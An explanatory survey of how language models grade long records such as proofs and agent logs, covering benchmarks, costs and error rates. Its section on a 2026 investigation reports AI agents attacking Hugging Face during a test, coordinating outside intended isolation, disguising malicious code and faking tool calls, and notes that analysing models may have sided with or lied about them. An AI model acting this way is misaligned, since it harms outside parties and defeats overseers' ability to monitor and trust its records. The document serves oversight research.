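A language model can help with this comparison, which is usually much less work than checking the proof. A 10,000-step proof may have a theorem that fits on one line. But the grader also has to check the definitions the theorem uses, and the definitions those depend on, because a mistake in any of them can change the theorem's meaning. Proofs in ordinary language can have a similar problem. For the research problems, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that each submitted proof addresses the problem it is supposed to solve.

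## Reading the logs of AI agents

Unlike a formal proof, an agent's log has no fixed rules for a valid step. Each step is typically a tool call, such as a search or a command, followed by the tool's output. This output covers only the part of the outside world the agent queried.

### How an error gets past every check

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 223-step log in which a team of agents plans a three-day trip for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returns lodging prices that are not marked as per night or total. From step 73, the accommodation agent records them as totals for two nights, including $317 for the apartment the team later chooses. A planning agent builds the budget on that figure, and a checking agent approves it twice. A manager then corrects a different sum but leaves the $317 unchanged. The $317 was the price per night, so flights and lodging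 together cost $1,230, which is over the limit before any food is included.

Local checks would pass the later steps, because each agrees with the recorded $317. Comparing step 73 with step 72 doesn't reveal the error either, because neither the search result nor any earlier step states the unit. To find the error, the grader has to know how the travel database defines a price.

Agents also make many mistakes that they later fix, so a grader has to distinguish these from the mistakes that remain. Harm can come from a combination of steps that are each acceptable on their own. For example, an agent may have good reasons to open a customer list in turn 12 and to upload a file to a public website in turn 340, but the upload is harmful if the file contains the list.

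### TRAIL and Who&When

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 logs from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. Four annotators marked 841 errors in the logs, and the model being tested has to list the errors in each log with their type and location. Measured in GPT-4.1's tokens, the research logs average 287,000 tokens and the bug-fixing logs 617,000. The longest has 7.5 million.

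The bug-fixing logs were too long for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these models have no scores on them. The longest research and bug-fixing logs would not fit in a context window of one million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a location accuracy of 54.6% on the research logs and 23.8% on the bug-fixing logs. When both the location and the type of error had to be right, its scores fell to 18.3% and 5.0%.

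Models located errors less accurately in longer logs (rank correlation −0.51). More reasoning helped a little. When Deshpande and colleagues lowered o3's reasoning effort from high to low, all its scores fell, but its score for naming the types of error fell only from 0.296 to 0.264, where 1 is perfect.

An outline of the log may not be enough to find the fault. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o only the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 of the TRAIL logs. GPT-4o came within two steps of the labelled fault in 18% of them and never named the exact step. Always guessing the middle step was right in 10% of the research logs and 3% of the bug-fixing logs.

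*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find the step where a team of agents made its decisive error. This is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The dataset, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed attempts. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps, and according to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), only 31 of those 126 exceed 2,000 tokens. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

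GPT-4o tried this in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or it went through the log step by step and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In the third method, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. A combined method used the whole log to pick the responsible agent and then went through that agent's steps one by one. These are the results on the 58 longer logs:

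| Method | Tokens used | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 4.4% | 43.1% |
| Repeated halving | 34,659 | 6.9% | 36.2% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| Combined | 149,177 | 12.3% | not reported |

A random guess would name the exact step 4.2% of the time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues conclude that reading in small pieces helps a model find the exact step, but on these logs, going step by step found it in about two more logs out of 58 than a single reading did. The combined method did better and used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three basic methods fell to nearly zero.

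On the short logs, the step-by-step method found the decisive error 25.5% of the time when the model had the correct answer to the agents' task, and 15.3% of the time when it didn't. Without the answer, none of the three methods matched a random guess, which is right 19% of the time on logs this short.

Switching to a reasoning model had mixed effects. On the longer logs, o1 found the exact step 13.8% of the time when it went step by step, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o and 6.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

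### Longer logs and newer models

Researchers released several larger datasets in 2026. *SearchAuditor* has 1,243 logs of failed runs by search agents. *TRAJDEBUG* has 486 logs from customer service and software engineering, each up to about 120 steps long. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers logs of 20 to 200 steps.

LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failed logs with an average of 156 steps. They come from travel planning, software repair, terminal tasks, web browsing and customer service. The average log has about 182,000 characters, or roughly 46,000 tokens at four characters per token, and the longest has about 300,000 tokens. All of them would fit into a context window of one million tokens, so overflow would not explain a low score by a model with a window of that size.

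Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested the three basic methods from Who&When and a method of their own, Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA):

1. RCTA cuts the log into segments of up to about 32,000 characters. A separate call summarises each segment and lists suspicious steps.
2. Another call combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run.
3. The system retrieves the original text of up to 80 suspicious steps, together with any earlier instructions that one agent gave another.
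4. A final call decides which step introduced the error and whether the agent was only following a faulty instruction.

The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the exact step.

| Steps in the log | Whole log | Step by step | Halving | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 18.6% |
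| 221–728 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 23.6% |
| All logs | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 24.1% |

The length groups contain different mixtures of tasks, so length may not explain the whole decline. But a similar decline appears within travel planning, where reading the whole log once gave the right answer 10.1% of the time for the third of logs with the least text and 1.3% for the third with the most. RCTA's accuracy fell only from 21.5% to 17.5%.

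Overall, a single reading of the log beat both checking it step by step and repeatedly halving it, the reverse of the result on Who&When. One likely reason is that a step-by-step grader stops at its first false alarm, and a long log gives it more chances to raise one. Halving a 145-step log takes about seven decisions in a row, and if each is right 70% of the time, all seven are right only 8% of the time. In a debate, the grader can use the debaters' disagreement to choose which half to examine, but here it has to choose without that help.

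RCTA avoids both problems by collecting suspects from the whole log before choosing one. It needs at least eight calls for a log of average length, with output limits totaling 38,000 tokens. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not give the other methods an equal token budget, so some of RCTA's advantage may come from the extra computation.

A system can find the relevant passage in a log and still give the wrong answer. In a test on 200 logs, RCTA retrieved excerpts containing the correct step 63% of the time, but its final answer was right only 28% of the time. About half of its errors therefore came after it had retrieved the correct step.

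The reading method mattered more than the choice among the stronger models. On the same 200 logs, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the exact step 17.0% of the time with a single reading and 30.0% with RCTA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 7.5% to 27.0%, so it did better with RCTA than GPT-5.6 Sol did with a single reading. Kimi K3 with RCTA had the best result, at 31.5%.

Further searching seems to help mainly on long logs. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a system that kept looking for new evidence did better on TRAIL than one that only reconsidered its first answer. On the shorter Who&When logs, the first attempt had already covered most of the evidence.

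*CodeTracer* (2026) gives some idea of how many tokens such a search takes. In its tests on coding agents' logs, all three models used roughly twice as many tokens on hard tasks as on easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4 used about 57,000 tokens and searched further into the logs than GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. It found 54.9% of the relevant steps, but only 40.5% of the steps it named were relevant.

### How far to trust the labels

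All these scores measure agreement with people who also had limited time. TRAIL's annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each log. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 12,000 tokens in 35 minutes, or 4% of an average research log. Annotators can skip much of a raw log because it is full of formatting. Deshpande and colleagues also report high agreement between annotators on a separate set of 63 logs. Still, the annotators probably missed some errors, and a model that reported one of these would get a lower score.

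Annotators of the LongRCA logs also typically took 30 to 40 minutes, and they used summaries written by a DeepSeek model to navigate them. When two annotators labelled the same log independently, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 logs because the labels were ambiguous, invalid or poorly supported.

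A model that names the labelled step 30% of the time is therefore much closer to human performance than it sounds. A model could score above 40.3%, because that figure compares first readings and the final labels had more scrutiny. Models are inconsistent too: when Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran RCTA three times on 30 logs, any two runs named the same step in only 50% to 57% of them.

Comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. For the 294 logs with more than one human label, the researchers picked one label at random per log and repeated this 10,000 times. In every repetition, RCTA identified the exact step more often than any other method.

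The need for human labels can also keep the longest logs out of a benchmark. Three experts spent 84 hours on Who&When and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang, Yin and colleagues left out most of the GAIA research questions for Magentic-One because its long logs were hard to annotate.

LongRCA Bench and Who&When contain only failed runs, and all but four of TRAIL's 148 logs contain errors. These benchmarks test whether a model can find the cause of a known failure, but they don't measure how often a grader would approve a bad run or reject a good one. Labeling a single "first mistake" also works poorly when harm comes from a combination of steps.

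### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to reconstruct what the agents did. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

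The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens, they would total 1.3 billion, and one person reading eight hours a day would need more than 20 years to read them. Many board entries also made no sense on their own, because agents had split each of about 6,000 files into hundreds or thousands of entries.

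Three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with one agent directing many others. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read themselves. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, and OpenAI eventually allowed the team to process 400 million tokens a minute.

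Checking the analysis was also hard. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice the missing data for some time, and they expect other errors remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in the time available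 without AI.

METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents, lied in its analysis. Some activity was missing from the record because transcripts had gaps or agents had communicated elsewhere. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful tampering might have left no trace. A grader that checks only whether a log is consistent would miss a well-made fake.

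To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

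## Whether current budgets and per-step reliability suffice

If a grader writes c reasoning tokens about each of T steps and checks every step k times, it needs

T · c · k

tokens in total. Developers publish output caps and prices, and the experiments give rough values of c, so anyone can estimate what a check of a given record would cost. Whether the verdict would be right depends on the error rates per step, which call for a separate calculation.

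### What a check costs

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists an output cap of 128,000 tokens for each of its latest models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same cap for OpenAI's most capable model. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists a cap of 384,000 tokens. According to Google Cloud's price list, Gemini 4 can write up to one million tokens in one response.

| Model | Output cap | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
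|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 128,000 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 128,000 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,000,000 | $4 | $20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 384,000 | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 128,000 | from $0.10 | from $0.50 |

The Gemini price applies from December 2026, and DeepSeek warns that its prices may change. OpenAI charges half price for batch requests, which suit work that can wait. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same discount.

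Measurements of c exist for only a few kinds of record, so the estimates below use a low and a high value for each:

- For a step of a program run, 3 and 90 tokens. These are the extremes per list item in the experiments of Tomlinson and colleagues, where the models had to process the items themselves. Checking a written step might take more or less.
- For a step of a prose proof, 700 and 2,800 tokens. The low value is roughly what gpt-oss-120B used in Mahdavi and colleagues' tests when it had a marking guide. The high value comes from Gupta and colleagues, whose system used 44,761 output tokens per question. Their worked example of a checked proof has 16 steps, and dividing by 16 gives about 2,800. This includes the cost of answering the question, rewriting the answer and retrying.
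- For a step of an agent's log, 240 and 1,400 tokens. The low value is the output limit of the RCTA method divided by the length of an average LongRCA log. The high value assumes that a log step needs as much work as a proof step did without a marking guide.

The sizes of the records are also partly guesses. The olympiad solutions of Pandit and colleagues average 9.3 steps. For longer proofs, the table uses an assumed ten steps and 1,000 tokens per page. For the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* in October 2026, it uses an assumed average of 25 pages. An agent that takes a step every 30 seconds takes about 3,000 steps a day, so at 1,000 tokens per step, its daily log is about three million tokens. The kernel checks the proofs in a Lean project of 100,000 lines, so the table counts only the definitions and theorem statements that a grader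 would compare with the original paper, assumed to be 1,000 lines.

Costs are for a single check (k = 1) at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra would cost 2.5 times as much, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about a twentieth as much. Asterisks mark extrapolations.

| Record | Steps | Reasoning tokens | Full calls at a cap of 128,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proof | 9.3 | 6,500–26,000 | 1 | $0.13–$0.52 |
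| 50-page paper* | 500 | 350,000–1.4 million | 3–11 | $7–$28 |
| 722 manuscripts* | 180,500 | 126–505 million | about 1,000–4,000 | $2,500–$10,000 |
| Statements of a large Lean project* | 1,000 | 700,000–2.8 million | 6–22 | $14–$56 |
| Day-long agent log* | 3,000 | 720,000–4.2 million | 6–33 | $14–$84 |
| Run of 10³ steps* | 1,000 | 3,000–90,000 | 1 | $0.06–$1.80 |
| Run of 10⁶ steps* | 1 million | 3–90 million | 24–704 | $60–$1,800 |
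| Run of 10⁹ steps* | 1 billion | 3–90 billion | about 23,000–700,000 | $60,000–$1.8 million |

Except for the billion-step run, these sums are small compared with the cost of human work. The experts in Pandit and colleagues' study took nearly ten minutes per step, and at that pace marking a 50-page paper would take about 80 hours.

However, a single call is often too small. A call capped at 128,000 tokens has room for between 46 and 183 steps of a prose proof, or 5 to 18 pages. Even a response of one million tokens would cover only 357 steps at the high value of c.

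Redoing a long run is also slow, because the model generates tokens one at a time. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, 90 billion tokens generated in sequence would take more than 28 years. Separate calls can check a full trace in parallel, so the main limit is the developer's tokens-per-minute allowance. OpenAI's highest standard limit for Astra is 40 million tokens per minute. At that rate, 90 billion tokens would take about 38 hours, or somewhat longer if the input counts towards the limit.

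### The cost of reading the record again

The table leaves out input tokens, which can cost more than the reasoning. A grader that makes one call for each of the 500 steps in a 50,000-token paper, and includes the whole paper every time, reads 25 million tokens. This costs $100 on Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $7 to $28 for the reasoning. A paper twice as long needs twice as many calls, each with twice as much input, so the input costs four times as much.

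Gupta and colleagues' system shows the same pattern on a small scale. It wrote about 8 times as many tokens as a single attempt at answering a question, but read 90 times as many (71,628 compared with 795).

Caching removes most of this cost by letting later calls reuse text that the model has already processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal $8. The 25 million tokens would then cost about $5 instead of $200.

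Tokens sometimes cost less in requests with short inputs. If an Astra request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and charges 1.5 times as much for the output. A request with 900,000 tokens of log and 100,000 tokens of reasoning costs $25.50. Splitting this into four requests, each with a quarter of the log, costs $14 in total.

### Errors in redoing a computation

A model that redoes a computation of T steps and makes an error with probability e at each step finishes without an error with probability

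(1 − e)ᵀ.

At its implied error rate on the running-total task, about 1 in 9,750 steps, GPT-5 has a 95% chance of completing about 500 steps without an error and a 99% chance of completing about 98. Its chance of completing a million steps without an error is practically zero, and raising that to 95% would require an error rate of about 1 in 20 million.

An output cap of 128,000 tokens allows 1,400 to 43,000 steps at the two values of c for program runs. Errors would therefore limit a grader that uses fewer tokens per step before the cap did, so a larger cap would not help it much.

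The formula assumes that all steps are equally risky and that the language model never repairs a mistake. Toby Ord proposed a similar model for AI agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It measures a task's length by the time a person would need and assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than a minute.

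A model that notices and corrects its mistakes behaves quite differently. Suppose it makes an error at one step in 1,000, and at every later step it has a 1% chance of noticing the error and repairing everything that followed from it. In the long run, the share of the time that its current result is right settles at

r / (r + e) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91%,

where r is the chance of a repair. The table compares this with a model that makes errors equally often but never repairs them.

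| Steps | Right at the end, without repairs | Right at the end, with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% |

A test of 100 steps would barely distinguish the two, although their results differ greatly at 10,000 steps. Repairs in this example also add only about 10% to the token count, because an error goes unnoticed for about 100 steps on average and those steps must be redone.

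Which account fits better probably depends on whether mistakes leave visible signs. A coding agent often learns of a mistake when a test fails, but nothing about a wrong running total shows that it is wrong. Errors can also make further errors more likely, as they did for the non-reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The chance of success then falls even faster than it would under a constant hazard.

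Chen and colleagues' program tests don't fit a constant error rate per executed step very well. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted the output of 93% of short runs and 77% of long ones. At a constant error rate, accuracy would fall that much if the long runs were only 3.6 times as long, but in the example program the long run has 200 times as many iterations. Across all the models and Python programs, accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points from the short input to the long one (95% interval 12.1 to 20.1). The poor fit is weak evidence of self-correction, since the models may have used shortcuts and the inputs differ in more than length.

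### Errors in checking a full trace

When a grader checks a full trace, a longer record doesn't make it more likely to miss a single fault, but it does make a false alarm more likely. With a false-alarm rate of f and independent errors, the grader rejects a sound record with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

| Steps | Sound records rejected at f = 1% | Largest f that keeps this at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9% | 0.57% |
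| 200 | 87% | 0.026% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.010% |
| 3,000 | nearly all | 0.0017% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly all | 0.000005% |

In Pandit and colleagues' tests, other graders' false alarms clustered in certain proofs, as GPT-5's did. Given how often they accepted individual sound steps, gpt-oss-120B would have accepted about 59% of sound proofs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31% if false alarms were independent across steps. They actually accepted 88% and 81%. A likely reason is that many of the false alarms were in flawed proofs, where a grader that has found one fault may also reject sound steps nearby.

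A fairer estimate of f uses only the sound proofs. GPT-5 accepted 86% of them, which over nine steps implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% per step, not the measured 5.7%. Even at 1.6%, GPT-5 would wrongly reject more than 5% of sound proofs longer than about three steps, and it would accept only about one in 4,000 sound proofs of 500 steps. False alarms therefore limit the checking of long prose proofs much more than the output cap does.

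If such a grader does accept a long record, that is still evidence that the record is sound. If a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate per step checks 1,000 records of 200 steps each, 900 of them sound and 100 with one fault, it accepts about 121 sound records and 3 faulty ones. So 98% of accepted records are sound, compared with 90% of all records. The developer learns almost nothing from a rejection, because 89% of rejected records are also sound.

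This suggests using the grader to find suspect steps rather than to give one verdict on the whole record. At a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, it would wrongly flag about eight of the 500 steps in a 50-page paper. An expert who takes ten minutes per step would spend 80 minutes on those eight, plus the time needed for the real faults. The expert would not see the faults the grader missed, and GPT-5 missed 21% of the faulty steps in the olympiad solutions.

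### What repeated checks can fix

Repeating each check and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate very quickly if the errors are independent. With k votes, a majority is wrong about a sound step with probability at most

(4f(1 − f))^(k/2).

To keep the share of rejected sound records below δ, it is therefore enough to have

k ≥ 2 · ln(T/δ) / ln(1 / (4f(1 − f))).

The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of T. With f = 1% and δ = 5%, the exact number is five for 200 or 1,000 steps, nine for a million and thirteen for a billion. Nine votes per step would raise the cost of the million-step run from $60–$1,800 to $540–$16,200. If the miss rate is 21% and misses are also independent, five votes reduce that rate to about 7%.

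When a model redoes a computation, voting has to happen at each step. Suppose the error rate is one in 1,000 and the run has 10,000 steps. If three calls compute each step and the majority result goes into the next, the whole run is right about 97% of the time and uses 30,000 single-step calls. If each attempt instead runs to the end before any vote, only about one attempt in 22,000 is right. The developer would need several times that many attempts to get the right answer more than once, and that number grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. The million-step Tower of Hanoi run succeeded because it used voting after every move.

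More votes cannot remove errors that a grader makes on every reading. With five independent votes per step, a grader with GPT-5's estimated false-alarm rate of 1.6% would reject a sound 500-step proof only about 2% of the time. If a tenth of those false alarms recurred on every reading, it would reject such a proof at least 56% of the time. Whether current graders can handle long proofs depends heavily on how many of their errors recur this way, and there is little data on this. Pandit and colleagues found that voting over short judgments did not help, and GPT-5 kept accepting some flawed proofs in Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, so the proportion of recurring errors is probably not small.

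A developer could measure how much of a grader's error is shared across repeated judgments by having it judge each of a few hundred known sound steps 20 times. False alarms will be spread thinly over many steps if the errors are independent, whereas a few steps will account for most of them if the errors are shared.

Different models might make different errors, so a developer could also combine their votes. Gupta and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between pairs of models that judged the same certified arguments. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.04 for one pair of open-weight models and −0.005 for another. It was 0.57 for an OpenAI model and a Claude model, which both judged 57 of the arguments. They both accepted 32 and both rejected 14.

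Voting needs graders whose errors are independent, and low agreement does not show that they are. Two accurate graders with independent errors would still agree on most verdicts because both would usually be right. If the sample contained a fair number of both sound and unsound arguments, a kappa near zero means that at least one grader in each pair was hardly distinguishing between them. The open-weight models also accepted 89% to 94% of the arguments, and such one-sided verdicts lower kappa. Gupta and colleagues stress that kappa measures consistency, so even the higher figure does not show that the two stronger models were right.

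### Splitting a record over many calls

Most records in the cost table need more than one call. Splitting a full program trace across calls is sound if every step is assigned to a call, each piece starts from the state where the previous piece ended, and the last state matches the claimed result. An ordinary program can enforce all three conditions without using reasoning tokens.

Proofs are harder to split. An example is Gupta and colleagues' 16-step version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Step 1 assumes that there are only finitely many, step 3 lists them as p₁ to pₙ, and step 5 defines N as their product plus one. Step 8 states that some prime q divides N, and step 13 states that none of the listed primes does, so step 14 concludes that q is not in the list. Step 15 notes the contradiction, and step 16 drops the assumption and states the result. A call can check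 step 14 given only steps 8 and 13.

Suppose that a later section of the paper cites step 3 for the claim that p₁ to pₙ are all the primes. In a call that includes only the citation and step 3, the grader will find that they match. But the citation is invalid because step 3 held only under the assumption, which ended at step 16. To catch this error, the grader needs a record of which assumptions each step depends on. Barkallah and colleagues' modules include this record, but ordinary papers often leave readers to work it out.

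Other faults also lie between the pieces:

- Two lemmas can each rely on the other. Every call then finds that its own lemma follows from what it cites. If the citations are explicit, an ordinary program can detect the circle.
- A division into cases can have a gap. One piece might deal with even numbers and another with odd numbers above 3, leaving out 1 and 3.
- A step can use a value that another piece has changed, such as a settings file that an agent edited hundreds of turns earlier.
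- Several acceptable steps can add up to a bad result, as when each purchase is reasonable but the total exceeds the budget.

Splitting a proof can also cause false alarms, because a call that sees only part of it often can't tell whether a premise is missing or was stated pages earlier. Gupta and colleagues sorted 4,547 objections that their judges raised against individual steps. Hidden premises accounted for 44% of them, misapplied theorems for 25%, invented citations for 15% and arithmetic for 11%. Nobody confirmed that these objections were correct. Even in Euclid's proof, one judge objected to step 2 because it shortened the name of the assumption, and another model overruled the objection.

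Checking every combination of steps for harm quickly becomes too expensive. A log of 3,000 steps has about 4.5 million pairs. At an assumed 20 tokens per pair, checking them all would take 90 million tokens and cost $1,800. Checking the 4.5 billion groups of three at the same rate would cost $1.8 million. A developer can reduce the cost by first listing the few hundred steps that touch customer data, money or outside systems and comparing only those. But the grader can then miss a harmful combination if any of its steps was left off the list.

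### Which records a grader can check

| Record | Can a developer afford it? | Is the verdict reliable enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proof | Yes, in one call | Useful, but GPT-5 passed 6% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones |
| 50-page prose proof | Yes, over several calls | Not as a certificate, but useful as a list of suspect steps |
| Lean project | Yes | Yes for the steps, which the kernel checks; people should still review the statements |
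| Run of 1,000 steps, result only | Yes, in one call | About 90% for simple steps at GPT-5's error rate, and probably less for real programs |
| Run of 1 million steps, result only | Yes, in money | Only with a vote at every step and a state small enough to pass on |
| Run of 1 million steps, full trace | Yes, over many calls | Plausible with about nine votes per step, if few errors are shared |
| Run of 1 billion steps | Rarely worth the money | Untested, and a single error in 20 billion checks is the scale required |
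| Day-long agent log | Yes, over several calls | No, since many faults lie between the pieces |

For program runs, this verdict matters little in practice when the developer can rerun the program, because rerunning takes less compute and is more reliable at every length in the table. If two capable debaters are available, debate could also cut the grader's own work on a million-step run to about 20 questions and one local check.

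The result for long prose proofs could change soon, since most of the error rates come from models released in 2025. To certify a 500-step proof with a single reading per step, a grader would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, which is 160 times lower than the estimate for GPT-5. With five votes per step, the false-alarm rate for individual readings could stay the same, but the rate of errors that recur on every reading would have to fall to about 0.01%. The miss rate would also have to fall, since one missed fault can invalidate the whole proof.

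Using more tokens is least likely to help with agent logs. A developer can afford to have a model read a day-long log several times, but the log may omit the facts that would reveal a fault, such as whether a price was per night. Improving the log would help more, for example by listing the earlier steps each action relied on and recording every change to files and settings. Many checks would then be local, and an ordinary program could do some of them.
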